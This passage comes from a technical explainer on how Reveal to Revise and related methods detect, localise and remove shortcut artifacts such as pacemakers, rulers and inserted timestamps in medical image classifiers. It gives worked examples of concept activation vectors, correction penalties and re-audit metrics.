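| Cardiomegaly training images with a pacemaker | AUROC, same proportions as in training | AUROC, balanced test set | Average absolute change | Average change after removal | Average change after addition |
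|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The first network clearly depended on pacemakers and had learned little about the heart itself. The third was trained on balanced data, so using pacemakers would not have helped it, yet its confidence changed by an average of 0.12. These changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so they were probably side effects of the editing. The second network's average change of 0.15 barely exceeds this rough baseline. Better evidence that it relied on pacemakers is that its confidence consistently fell when they were removed, by 0.14 on average.

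These results show that a network will use pacemakers if they help it predict the labels in its training data, but they don't show how strongly Pahde and colleagues' own chest X-ray classifier relied on them. The insertion tests in their 2025 paper covered only artifacts they had planted themselves, so the only evidence that the classifier used pacemakers is the cluster and the neuron from their search.

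Even after tests show that the model depends on pacemakers, it is debatable whether they are an artifact. Pacemakers are a common treatment for heart disease, so a pacemaker is real evidence about a patient's health, and the correlation is unlikely to be specific to one hospital. Doctors sometimes use signs of treatment in a diagnosis. In the retinopathy study, for instance, scars from laser treatment help them determine the grade.

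The argument against using the pacemaker is that the classifier is meant to detect an enlarged heart, which is visible from the heart's size and shape. A model that relies on the device may wrongly flag a patient who has a pacemaker and a normal heart. It may also miss an enlarged heart in someone not yet treated, for whom the diagnosis could matter most.

Pahde and colleagues treat the pacemaker as an artifact, which makes sense for a model that assesses heart size. If the model were meant to estimate a patient's overall risk of heart disease from everything in the X-ray, relying on the pacemaker could be legitimate. Reviewers therefore need a precise description of the task before they can decide whether a concept is an artifact.

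## How are the affected images and pixels located?

Once reviewers have confirmed an artifact, developers need to find the other images that contain it. For some correction methods, they also need to find the pixels it occupies. R2R uses a CAV to find both.

### From a few images to a labelled dataset

A developer first gives the label $t = 1$ to the artifact images found so far and $t = 0$ to all others, some of which probably contain the artifact too. The next step is to fit a CAV $h$ to these labels in one layer of the network. Every image $x$ then gets a bias score, which is the projection of its activations $a(x)$ onto the CAV:

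$$s(x) = h^\top a(x) = \sum_j h_j\, a_j(x).$$

Suppose a layer has three neurons, an image produces the activations (2, 0, 1), and the CAV is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The score is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. An image with the activations (0, 3, 1) scores only 0.6. Its second neuron is very active but has zero weight in the CAV.

A person then checks the highest-scoring images labelled clean and corrects any wrong labels. Refitting the CAV changes the ranking and may move more missed images to the top, so the process repeats until the labels stop changing.

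This inner loop changes only the labels and the CAV, not the network. A full round also includes correcting the network and auditing it again, so refitting the CAV for rulers five times is still part of a single round.

The labels can stop changing before they are all correct. If a reviewer inspects 20 images at a time and none of them contains a ruler, the loop ends, even if the 21st does contain one. In Pahde and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, the reviewer sees only images currently labelled clean, so an image that someone wrongly labelled as an artifact at the start would keep its label unless the reviewer checked the initial set separately.

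The 2025 paper also describes a version of the score that replaces activations with relevances for one chosen class. This could help when a concept is an artifact for one class but valid for another, because an image scores highly only if the concept affects the prediction of the chosen class.

### Two ways to fit a CAV

The usual way to fit a CAV is with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. With the labels written as $t_i = +1$ for artifact images and $t_i = -1$ for clean ones, it solves

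$$\min_{h,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(h^\top a_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_2 .$$

Here $a_i$ are the activations for image $i$, and $b$ shifts the boundary. The first term penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second term keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this term.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argued that the weights of such a classifier often point in the wrong direction. They proposed the Pattern-CAV as an alternative. An SVM predicts the label from the activations, whereas a Pattern-CAV comes from a regression that predicts each neuron's activation from the label. With the labels 1 and 0, the solution is

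$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\sigma_t^2} = \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. The Pattern-CAV is thus simply the average activation of the artifact images minus that of the clean ones.

The SVM and the Pattern-CAV can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose one neuron responds to both rulers and hair, and a second responds only to hair. If $t$ represents the ruler and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of hair, their activations are $a_1 = t + \varepsilon$ and $a_2 = \varepsilon$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels out the hair and leaves $t$, so the SVM's weights will be close to the direction (1, −1). But adding a ruler to an image changes only the first neuron, so the true direction of the ruler concept is (1, 0). The Pattern-CAV recovers this direction if hair is equally common in both groups of images.

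The SVM-CAV is better for finding rulers in this example because hair doesn't affect its score. A Pattern-CAV could score a very hairy image without a ruler higher than an image with a ruler and little hair. However, the SVM-CAV is worse for correcting the model, because moving activations along (1, −1) also changes the neuron for hair, which has nothing to do with rulers. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend SVM-CAVs for detecting an artifact and Pattern-CAVs for correction methods that rely on the artifact's direction.

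Pahde and colleagues tested Pattern-CAVs and SVM-CAVs on concepts whose true direction they could measure by comparing the activations of the same image with and without the concept. They added timestamps to skin images and extra brightness to hand X-rays, and also used FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds assembled from interchangeable parts. Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 on all three datasets, but SVM-CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

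The wrong direction can also distort the sensitivity tests used to confirm an artifact. In a two-dimensional simulation, the researchers built a classifier that was insensitive to a concept. The Pattern-CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but the SVM-CAV gave values that varied with the orientation of the unrelated noise.

Classifier weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, an unregularised logistic regression makes that neuron's weight 1,000 times smaller, although the neuron now accounts for more of the difference between the groups. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, but researchers often skip this step. SVM-CAVs are sensitive to $\lambda$ and to random seeds when there are few examples. This suggests that the first ranking in the relabelling loop, which relies on the fewest confirmed images, is the least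 stable.

Pattern-CAVs ignore unrelated features only if these are equally common in both groups. If a developer compares the band-aid images in ISIC 2019, which all show moles, with clean images from every class, the difference between the averages will include features of moles as well as of band-aids. Comparing mole images with and without band-aids avoids this problem.

### How well the scores find artifacts

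In 2025, Pahde and colleagues measured how well bias scores separated artifact images from clean ones in unseen test data. They compared SVM-CAVs with single neurons, using separate validation data to choose the best neuron in each layer.

They reported average precision and AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank artifact images above clean ones. To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranking, notes at each artifact image what share of the images so far contain the artifact, and averages these shares. When artifacts are rare, average precision better reflects a reviewer's workload, because even a small percentage of high-scoring clean images can fill the top of the list. The table shows the results for the third of the four blocks in ResNet50.

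| Artifact | AUROC, CAV | AUROC, best neuron | Average precision, CAV | Average precision, best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Microscope circle (inserted) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp (inserted) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Extra brightness (inserted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

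The CAV did at least as well as the best neuron for every artifact in this block. AUROC alone can be misleading. For pacemakers, the best neuron had an AUROC of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.20, so a reviewer would have had to look through many clean X-rays to find the pacemakers.

In other layers, single neurons were sometimes better than the CAV. In the last block of ResNet50, one neuron found pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the CAV. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a neuron scored 0.83 for timestamps, while the CAV scored 0.43. Checking whether the network already has a neuron dedicated to the artifact can therefore be useful.

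The choice of layer mattered a lot for some artifacts. The average precision of the pacemaker CAV in VGG-16 was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer, 0.62 in the seventh and 0.87 in the tenth. Early layers mostly represent simple features such as colours and edges, which may not be enough to recognise a pacemaker. The CAV for extra brightness, a much simpler feature, scored at least 0.97 in every layer tested. For some artifacts, a linear boundary may not separate the two groups well in any layer.

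The scores also revealed errors in the existing labels, which came from Anders and colleagues for rulers and from Weng and colleagues for pacemakers. When Pahde and colleagues looked at examples from the top 1% of the supposedly clean images, they found rulers and pacemakers that the annotators had missed, as well as a skin image with barely visible marker ink. Some of the highest-scoring images without an inserted artifact contained natural artifacts similar to the inserted circles and timestamps.

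The evaluation counts such images as errors even though the CAV ranked them correctly, so some of the average precision values may be too low. However, the researchers showed only examples and did not report how many missing labels they recovered, how much the ranking improved with each refit, or how many images a person had to inspect before the labels stopped changing. The results support using a CAV to rank images, but they don't show how much work the full loop saves.

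### Finding images without fitting a CAV

A CAV requires labelled examples, but developers can look for directions without labels by applying a method such as principal component analysis to the activations. Someone still has to inspect the directions to find one that represents the artifact. There may not be one, because the method derives directions only from the statistics of the activations.

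Sparse autoencoders are another option. They re-express a network's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses a feature's activation to score whether a concept is present and to derive masks. The scores correlated at 0.71 with those of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP's scores are only a substitute for human labels, so this is weaker evidence than a test against known artifacts. Pahde and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as a way to separate entangled concepts in future versions of R2R.

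*S²COPE* (2026) describes concepts in words. Without being given the names of any artifacts, its concept generator produced phrases such as "green circular patch" for a set of 29,967 skin images. The researchers then filtered the images by the relevant concepts to find those with coloured calibration patches. Of the images selected, 95.5% contained a patch (precision), and the filter found 83.4% of all the images with patches (recall). The researchers used existing patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter by, so this method also relied partly on labels.

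### From a score to a mask

The bias score indicates that an image probably contains a ruler, but not where the ruler is. In the 2025 experiments, the CAV had one weight per channel and the activations were max-pooled, which makes the score largely independent of the artifact's position. R2R recovers the position with LRP. Instead of explaining the score for a class such as melanoma, LRP explains the bias score itself. The backward pass starts in the CAV's layer with the relevances

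$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying the two lists element by element. In the three-neuron example, the relevances are 1.6, 0 and 0.6, which add up to the score of 2.2. LRP passes the 1.6 and the 0.6 back through the earlier layers to the pixels. The resulting heatmap is brightest where the image contributed most to the bias score. The same procedure works for a single neuron if the CAV is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others.

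Developers can use the heatmap directly as a soft mask, in which each pixel has a degree of membership, or turn it into a binary mask. For the latter, Pahde and colleagues used Otsu's method, which tries every possible threshold $\tau$ and chooses the one that maximises

$$\sigma_B^2(\tau) = w_0(\tau)\, w_1(\tau)\, \bigl(\mu_0(\tau) - \mu_1(\tau)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. The method returns a threshold even when the heatmap contains only noise, so a clean image would get a mask too. R2R avoids this by creating masks only for images labelled as containing the artifact, so this step also depends on correct labels.

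Vision transformers need a different approach because there is no reliable version of LRP for them, according to Pahde and colleagues. They divided each image into superpixels, small regions of similar colour, and used SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory, to estimate how much each superpixel contributed to the bias score. The masks can only follow superpixel borders, so they can't accurately outline an artifact that covers half of a superpixel.

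### How well the masks fit

Pahde and colleagues compared the masks with true ones for two artifacts they had inserted themselves. They measured what percentage of the heatmap's relevance was inside the true mask, and how well the binary mask $M$ overlapped with the true mask $G$. The overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU),

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the masks have no pixels in common. The table also repeats how well a CAV in the same layer found the timestamp images.

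| Layer | Timestamp: average precision in finding images | Timestamp: relevance inside true mask | Timestamp: IoU | Microscope circle: relevance inside true mask | Microscope circle: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, layer 4 | 0.85 | 18% | 0.26 | 50% | 0.14 |
| VGG-16, layer 7 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.58 | 45% | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, layer 10 | 0.74 | 53% | 0.60 | 45% | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 0.43 | 44% | 0.52 | 32% | 0.08 |
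| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.87 | 28% | 0.42 | 55% | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.87 | 63% | 0.68 | 49% | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.65 | 48% | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.94 | 69% | 0.58 | 40% | 0.04 |

The layer that is best for finding affected images is not always best for creating masks. Of the four layers tested in VGG-16, the fourth was the best at finding images with timestamps but the worst at locating the timestamps within them. A developer may therefore need to fit one CAV for labelling images and another for creating masks. The best layer also depends on the artifact. In the 2023 experiments with VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues located band-aids in the fourth convolutional layer, skin markers in the sixth, and rulers and "L" markers in the last.

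The masks for the microscope circle were poor in every layer, with an IoU of at most 0.16. Both networks responded mainly to the circle's border, while the true mask covered its entire area. A mask that contains only the border misses most of that area, so the overlap was low even though about half of the relevance was inside the true mask.

The heatmap may still have been an accurate explanation of the network, since a sharp circular edge could be enough for it to recognise the artifact. But a developer who wants to cut out the circle, or to penalise the model for using it, needs the whole area. A different layer or threshold would probably not solve this, because LRP can only highlight the parts of the image that influenced the score.

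Reveal to Revise had no true masks to compare with for rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, and showed only examples. IoU therefore can't be used to detect incomplete masks for these real artifacts, so someone has to check a sample of the masks by eye.

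## How is the model corrected?

Pahde and colleagues (2025) point out that full retraining is often infeasible when a model is corrected repeatedly. Developers therefore either fine-tune the existing model briefly or leave its weights unchanged and edit its activations during prediction.

| Method | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | artifact masks | fine-tunes the model to be less sensitive to the masked pixels |
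| CDEP | artifact masks | fine-tunes the model so that the masked pixels contribute less |
| a-ClArC | CAV | adds the artifact to the activations of all images during fine-tuning |
| p-ClArC | CAV | removes the artifact from the activations at every prediction |
| Reactive p-ClArC | CAV and a condition | does the same, but only for images that meet the condition |
| RR-ClArC | CAV | fine-tunes the model to be less sensitive to the artifact's direction |

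Fitting a CAV requires only a label for each image, which takes much less work to produce than a mask. CAVs also work for artifacts that have no specific location in the image.

### Penalising the use of masked pixels

Fine-tuning normally minimises a classification loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. RRR and CDEP add a penalty for using the artifact:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{penalty}}.$$

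The value of $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty counts. RRR stands for Right for the Right Reasons, a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017. It uses the input gradient, which indicates how much the classification loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the mask $M(x)$ is 1 inside the artifact and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \lVert \nabla_x L_{\text{class}}(f(x), y) \circ M(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

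Multiplying the gradient by the mask discards its values outside the artifact, so the penalty is zero if slight changes to the artifact's pixels don't affect the loss.

Gradients in deep networks vary a lot, so Pahde and colleagues used a more stable version in 2023. They took the gradient of the score $f_p$ of the predicted class and calculated the cosine similarity between its absolute values and the mask:

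$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{|\nabla_x f_p(x)| \cdot M(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x f_p(x) \rVert_2\, \lVert M(x) \rVert_2}.$$

This cosine penalty ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on where the gradient is large, not on its overall size. With the original formula, a model can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to every pixel, including those of the lesion. To reduce the cosine penalty, it has to become less sensitive to the artifact relative to the rest of the image.

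CDEP (Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization) uses importance scores from the forward pass instead of gradients. These scores estimate how much a chosen set of pixels contributes to the output. With $\beta(x_M)$ for the masked pixels and $\beta(x - x_M)$ for the rest of the image, the penalty for one class score is

$$L_{\text{CDEP}} = \frac{e^{\beta(x_M)}}{e^{\beta(x_M)} + e^{\beta(x - x_M)}} .$$

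It is 0.5 if both parts are equally important and approaches zero as the artifact becomes less important than the rest.

### Adding or removing the artifact in the activations

Both original ClArC methods move an image's activations along the CAV $h$:

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\, h .$$

Reveal to Revise chooses $\gamma(x)$ separately for each image so that the image's bias score reaches a target value. The target is the average score of clean images for p-ClArC (projective ClArC) and the average score of artifact images for a-ClArC (augmentive ClArC).

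In the earlier example with three neurons, an image had the activations (2, 0, 1), the CAV was (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the bias score was 2.2. If clean images have an average score of 0.4, p-ClArC has to lower the score by 1.8. Since this CAV has length 1, $\gamma$ is −1.8, and the activations become

$$(2, 0, 1) - 1.8 \times (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (0.56,\; 0,\; -0.08).$$

The later layers then calculate the prediction from these values. This requires no further training, but the edited activations may be unlike any that occurred during the original training. For example, many layers replace negative outputs with zero, so the next layer would never have received a value like −0.08.

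The other image in that example had the activations (0, 3, 1) and a score of 0.6. If artifact images score 2.0 on average, a-ClArC changes this image's activations to (1.12, 3, 1.84) during fine-tuning but keeps its label. Because a-ClArC does this for images of every class, the artifact no longer helps to predict the label, and the later layers can learn to ignore it. After fine-tuning, the model processes images without edits to their activations.

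In contrast, p-ClArC edits every image, even those without the artifact. It would change the activations (0, 3, 1) to (−0.16, 3, 0.88) even if that image were clean. Reactive p-ClArC, which Bareeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the edit only under a condition, such as when the CAV indicates that the artifact is present or the model predicts a certain class.

### Penalising sensitivity to the CAV

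RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC) applies the idea behind RRR inside the network. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed it because a-ClArC and p-ClArC can't correct a single class and may only partly remove the model's dependence on an artifact. Its penalty is the square of the sensitivity used in TCAV:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \bigl(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the CAV's layer. Suppose the gradient of a class score is (0.5, 0.2, 0). Its product with the CAV (0.8, 0, 0.6) is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.16. Fine-tuning might change the gradient to (0.3, 0.2, −0.4), which brings the penalty to zero. The model still uses all three neurons, but a small step toward the artifact no longer changes the score.

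Developers have to freeze the CAV's layer and all earlier layers during fine-tuning, because otherwise the artifact's direction could change. They can apply the penalty to one class or to all classes. To apply it to all classes, Dreyer and colleagues multiplied each class score by a random +1 or −1 for every image and summed the results before taking the gradient. Without the random signs, opposite effects on two classes could cancel out and go unpenalized.

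Reveal to Revise tests the method on three inserted artifacts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a timestamp in ImageNet photographs, and a barely visible text message hidden in the pixel values of skin images. Three networks were trained on each dataset. RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on test images with the artifact in all nine cases, tying with p-ClArC in one.

With VGG-16 on the brightened X-rays, for example, RR-ClArC raised this accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7%. RRR left it at 49.8%, because a mask covering the whole image can't separate the artifact from the hand. RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 5.5 percentage points. It added about 20% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73% for RRR.

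### Results for an inserted text

In their 2023 experiments, Pahde and colleagues wrote "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma training images, varying the text's size, position and rotation. They then added the text to every test image. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a percentage on these test images.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
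| None | 7.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| RRR | 39.2 | 70.4 | 65.8 |
| CDEP | 7.2 | 60.9 | not tested |
| a-ClArC | 12.5 | 52.9 | 72.4 |
| p-ClArC | 7.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |

The uncorrected networks scored between 79.0 and 84.7 on untouched test images. RRR was the only method that helped VGG-16 much, and it still left the network far below its normal performance. RRR reduced the share of relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, so the model largely stopped relying on the text but did not learn to diagnose the altered images well.

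Pahde and colleagues concluded that the artifact's signal was too strong for this network and that fine-tuning only the last layers was not enough to teach it another strategy. The frozen earlier layers still passed on the same features, and the last layers could only combine them differently. If those features mostly represent the text whenever it is present, they may contain little useful information about the lesion. Fine-tuning more layers might help, but it could also introduce new shortcuts.

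The restriction to the last layers can't be the whole explanation, because it also applied to ResNet-18, and RRR raised that network's score to 70.4. VGG-16 also recovered better on another task. When the researchers inserted the text into half of the hand X-rays from the youngest age group, VGG-16's accuracy on altered test images rose from 13.6% to 64.7% with a-ClArC and to 58.5% with RRR.

For EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC gave the best F1 score on the skin images but left the share of relevance on the text almost unchanged, at 63.9% before and 65.6% after. Pahde and colleagues suggest this is because a-ClArC encourages the model to develop other strategies rather than directly penalising use of the artifact.

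### Results for a microscope circle, a timestamp and extra brightness

The 2025 paper replaced a-ClArC and CDEP with RR-ClArC and reactive p-ClArC. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the artifact inserted.

| Correction | Circle: clean | Circle: inserted | Timestamp: clean | Timestamp: inserted | Brightness: clean | Brightness: inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
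| None | 87% | 28% | 97% | 62% | 81% | 44% |
| RRR with true masks | 84% | 51% | 97% | 82% | – | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86% | 76% | 97% | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| p-ClArC | 82% | 59% | 83% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
| Reactive p-ClArC | 87% | 60% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

RR-ClArC was the most effective method for all three artifacts and almost eliminated the effect of the timestamp and the brightness. The microscope circle still lowered the model's performance by 10 percentage points. In VGG-16, however, RRR did better than RR-ClArC on the circle (73% versus 64%) and slightly better on the timestamp. Developers therefore can't rely on one method for every network.

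In VGG-16, RRR reached 73% accuracy with the circle using either automatic binary masks or true ones, although the automatic masks covered little more than the circle's border. This may have been enough because the network responded mainly to that border. ResNet50 did better with true masks, reaching 51% accuracy with the circle, compared with 43% using automatic ones.

The CAV methods also worked well for the ECG model, which had wrongly predicted a thickened left ventricle in 43% of recordings with inserted noise. RR-ClArC reduced this rate to 9%, and both versions of p-ClArC reduced it to 2%, while RRR reduced it only to 32%.

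The CAV methods achieved little in vision transformers. The transformer for skin images had an accuracy of 27% when the circle was present. RRR with true masks raised this to 59%, but none of the CAV methods got above 31%. RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity along the CAV to zero, but accuracy stayed low, so the artifact was probably still affecting the prediction through other directions.

Each penalty also needs a suitable $\lambda$, which the researchers chose by trying many values on validation data. For RR-ClArC, these values ranged from 10 for some vision transformers to 5 trillion for the ResNet50 trained on X-rays, so a value that works for one network may have no effect in another.

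### Collateral damage to valid concepts

A correction can weaken valid concepts along with the artifact, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. This happens when the network represents the two in overlapping ways or when the CAV is imprecise, as in the earlier example of rulers and hair.

The largest losses came from p-ClArC, which left two models wrong on most clean skin images. It reduced VGG-16's accuracy on these images from 85% to 42% in the experiment with the microscope circle, and EfficientNet-B0's from 84.2% to 19.7% in Dreyer and colleagues' experiment with the hidden message.

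Reactive p-ClArC largely avoided this problem. In the VGG-16 experiment, accuracy on clean images was 84%, because the method left most of them unedited. On images with the circle, the two versions performed almost equally, at 59% and 58%. When an image contains the artifact, the edit still removes any valid concept mixed up with it.

Even a precise correction can do harm if it applies to every class. Dreyer and colleagues inserted their timestamp only into photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but ImageNet also includes digital clocks and scoreboards, which a model should recognise partly by their digits. a-ClArC and p-ClArC reduced accuracy for these and similar classes, as did RR-ClArC when applied to all classes. RRR and RR-ClArC avoided this drop in accuracy when they penalised only the tench score. Penalising only one class's score could also help with the retinopathy model that gave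 aneurysms too much weight for grade 1.

A better CAV can also limit the damage. Dreyer and colleagues compared several ways of fitting the CAV for RR-ClArC and got the highest accuracy on artifact images with Pattern-CAVs, which they called signal-CAVs. In their tests, increasing $\lambda$ improved this accuracy up to a point, but beyond that the penalty began to reduce overall performance.

VGG-16 performed worse on images with the microscope circle after p-ClArC than after RRR. Pahde and colleagues explain that removing a shortcut doesn't necessarily give the model a valid way to make the diagnosis. RRR fine-tunes the network, which lets it learn a different strategy, whereas p-ClArC leaves its weights unchanged.

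### Removing the artifact from the images with a concept dictionary

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, propose removing artifacts from the input rather than from the network. Their method, DictXAI, describes an image $x$ as a weighted sum of dictionary elements $d_j$, which are simple patterns such as short strokes or edges at various angles. It finds the weights $\alpha_j$ by solving

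$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{2}\Bigl\lVert \sum_{j} \alpha_j d_j - x \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |\alpha_j| .$$

The first term makes the sum resemble the image, and the second sets most weights to zero, so each image uses only a few elements. DictXAI stores a remainder, $d_0$, containing whatever the elements don't reproduce, so the classifier still receives exactly the original image.

An attribution method such as LRP then assigns a relevance to each element. A simpler option is to subtract one element from the image and measure how much the output changes:

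$$R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j).$$

If the most relevant dictionary elements depict an artifact, developers can remove them. Schnake and colleagues argue that this blocks the shortcut at its source and prevents it from returning through other parts of the network. That would be an advantage over suppressing a single direction, which was not enough to correct the vision transformers. Because the dictionary doesn't depend on the network, developers can also use it to compare different models.

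The approach requires elements that depict the artifact without depicting valid features. An edge element that fits the markings on a ruler might also fit the border of a lesion, so removing it would again damage valid features. Parts of the artifact could also stay in the remainder. A dictionary learned from the data usually leaves a smaller remainder than one made of predefined patterns, but its elements can be harder to interpret.

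### Teaching vision transformers what to look at

RRR and ClArC specify what a model shouldn't use, so someone has to find the artifact first. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) instead specifies what the model should use. A language model lists visual features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. GroundedSAM, a vision-language tool that outlines objects described in words, then marks these features in the training images. This creates a mask $S$ of desirable pixels without manual annotation.

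The method uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, to calculate a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1 for each position $p$ in the image. Elisha and colleagues consider AttnLRP stable and faithful, whereas Pahde and colleagues saw no reliable version of LRP for these networks. Fine-tuning minimises two penalties:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} \log \Phi_p, \qquad L_{\text{non-concept}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \notin S} \log(1 - \Phi_p),$$

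where $\bar S$ is the area outside the mask. The first is high if the model gives little relevance to the listed features, and the second is high if it gives much relevance to anything else. These penalties alone would severely reduce accuracy, so a third term rewards the model for keeping its original predictions.

Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. They report better accuracy on five benchmarks with unusual images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles, and the improvement extended to classes left out of the fine-tuning. These benchmarks contain everyday objects, so the results don't show whether the method would remove a shortcut in medical images.

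Using the method on skin lesions would require a language model that knows the relevant signs and a tool that can outline them. The list of features could also introduce a shortcut. Elisha and colleagues suggest, for example, that water can help a model recognise a duck, but a model that relies on water may fail when the duck is on land. The term that preserves the original predictions is also risky because it uses the model's own answers instead of the true labels. If the model classified a melanoma as a mole because of a band-aid, this term encourages it to repeat the mistake.

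## How does a re-audit tell whether the correction worked?

A re-audit checks whether the corrected model still depends on the artifact and whether it still recognises the disease. R2R measures accuracy on untouched and poisoned test images, artifact relevance, and how far the TCAV score is from 0.5, then repeats the search for suspicious clusters. A model that still uses the shortcut can do well on any one of these checks.

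### The comparison model

Pahde and colleagues compared each corrected model with a control that they fine-tuned without any correction. In 2023, they trained the last layers of both for ten epochs. The original model would be a less fair comparison, because a few more epochs of ordinary training can also change a model's accuracy.

In the 2025 experiments, ResNet50's accuracy on images with the inserted timestamp was 60% after the original training and 62% in the control. With extra brightness, it was 42% and 44%. These gains are much smaller than those from RR-ClArC, but some corrections for real artifacts achieved no more. On images with pasted band-aids, ResNet-18 scored 76.8% without correction and 77.1% with RRR. The results include no error ranges, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

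The control accounts for the extra training, but not for other side effects of a penalty. Developers could test for these by fine-tuning another copy of the model with a penalty on a random patch the same size as the artifact.

### What each measure can miss

Accuracy on the original test set mainly shows whether the correction hurt the model's overall performance. It can't show that the shortcut is gone, because the shortcut helps on those images. It can also miss damage to rare classes. In the 2023 experiment with the inserted text, a-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy on untouched skin images from 86.9% to 88.9% but lowered its F1 score from 79.0% to 76.5%, which can happen when a model gets better at a common class, such as moles, and worse at rarer ones.

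Accuracy on a poisoned test set shows how much the artifact changes the model's decisions, but the result only applies to the artifact as the developers inserted it. A model that classifies images correctly despite a small ruler at the edge might still fail when a larger ruler is next to the lesion.

Artifact relevance is a percentage, so it can fall even if the artifact contributes as much as before. Suppose a band-aid contributes 6 points to a class score of 10. If fine-tuning leaves that contribution unchanged but raises the contribution of the rest of the image from 4 to 9 points, artifact relevance drops from 60% to 40%.

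The percentage also depends on the artifact's size. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, corrected for size when they measured how strongly heatmaps focused on the chest. They divided the region's share of the attribution by its share of the image area:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution in the region}}{\text{share of the image area}}.$$

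$E$ is 1 when a region's share of the relevance equals its share of the image. An artifact that receives 42% of the relevance has an $E$ of 1.05 if it covers 40% of the image, but 21 if it covers 2%. After RR-ClArC, 42% of ResNet50's relevance was still on the microscope circle, down from 55%, although its accuracy on images with the circle had risen sharply. The circle is large, so it is hard to tell whether 42% is a lot without knowing its area.

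Even when a heatmap focuses on the right region, it is weak evidence that a particular diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at another US hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. They tested whether $E$ could distinguish correct positive findings from false alarms. For their convolutional network, the AUROC was 0.484 at the training hospital, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Vietnam. When they added $E$ to an error detector based on the model's confidence, the AUROC never rose by more than 0.011. It fell for the convolutional network in Vietnam, because the detector had learned from the training hospital's data that errors were slightly more likely when the heatmap focused more on the chest, and in Vietnam the opposite was true.

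They studied the chest as a whole, in uncorrected models, and mostly used an attribution method other than LRP. So their results don't rule out using artifact relevance averaged over many images, but they are a reason not to trust a single diagnosis just because its heatmap looks clean.

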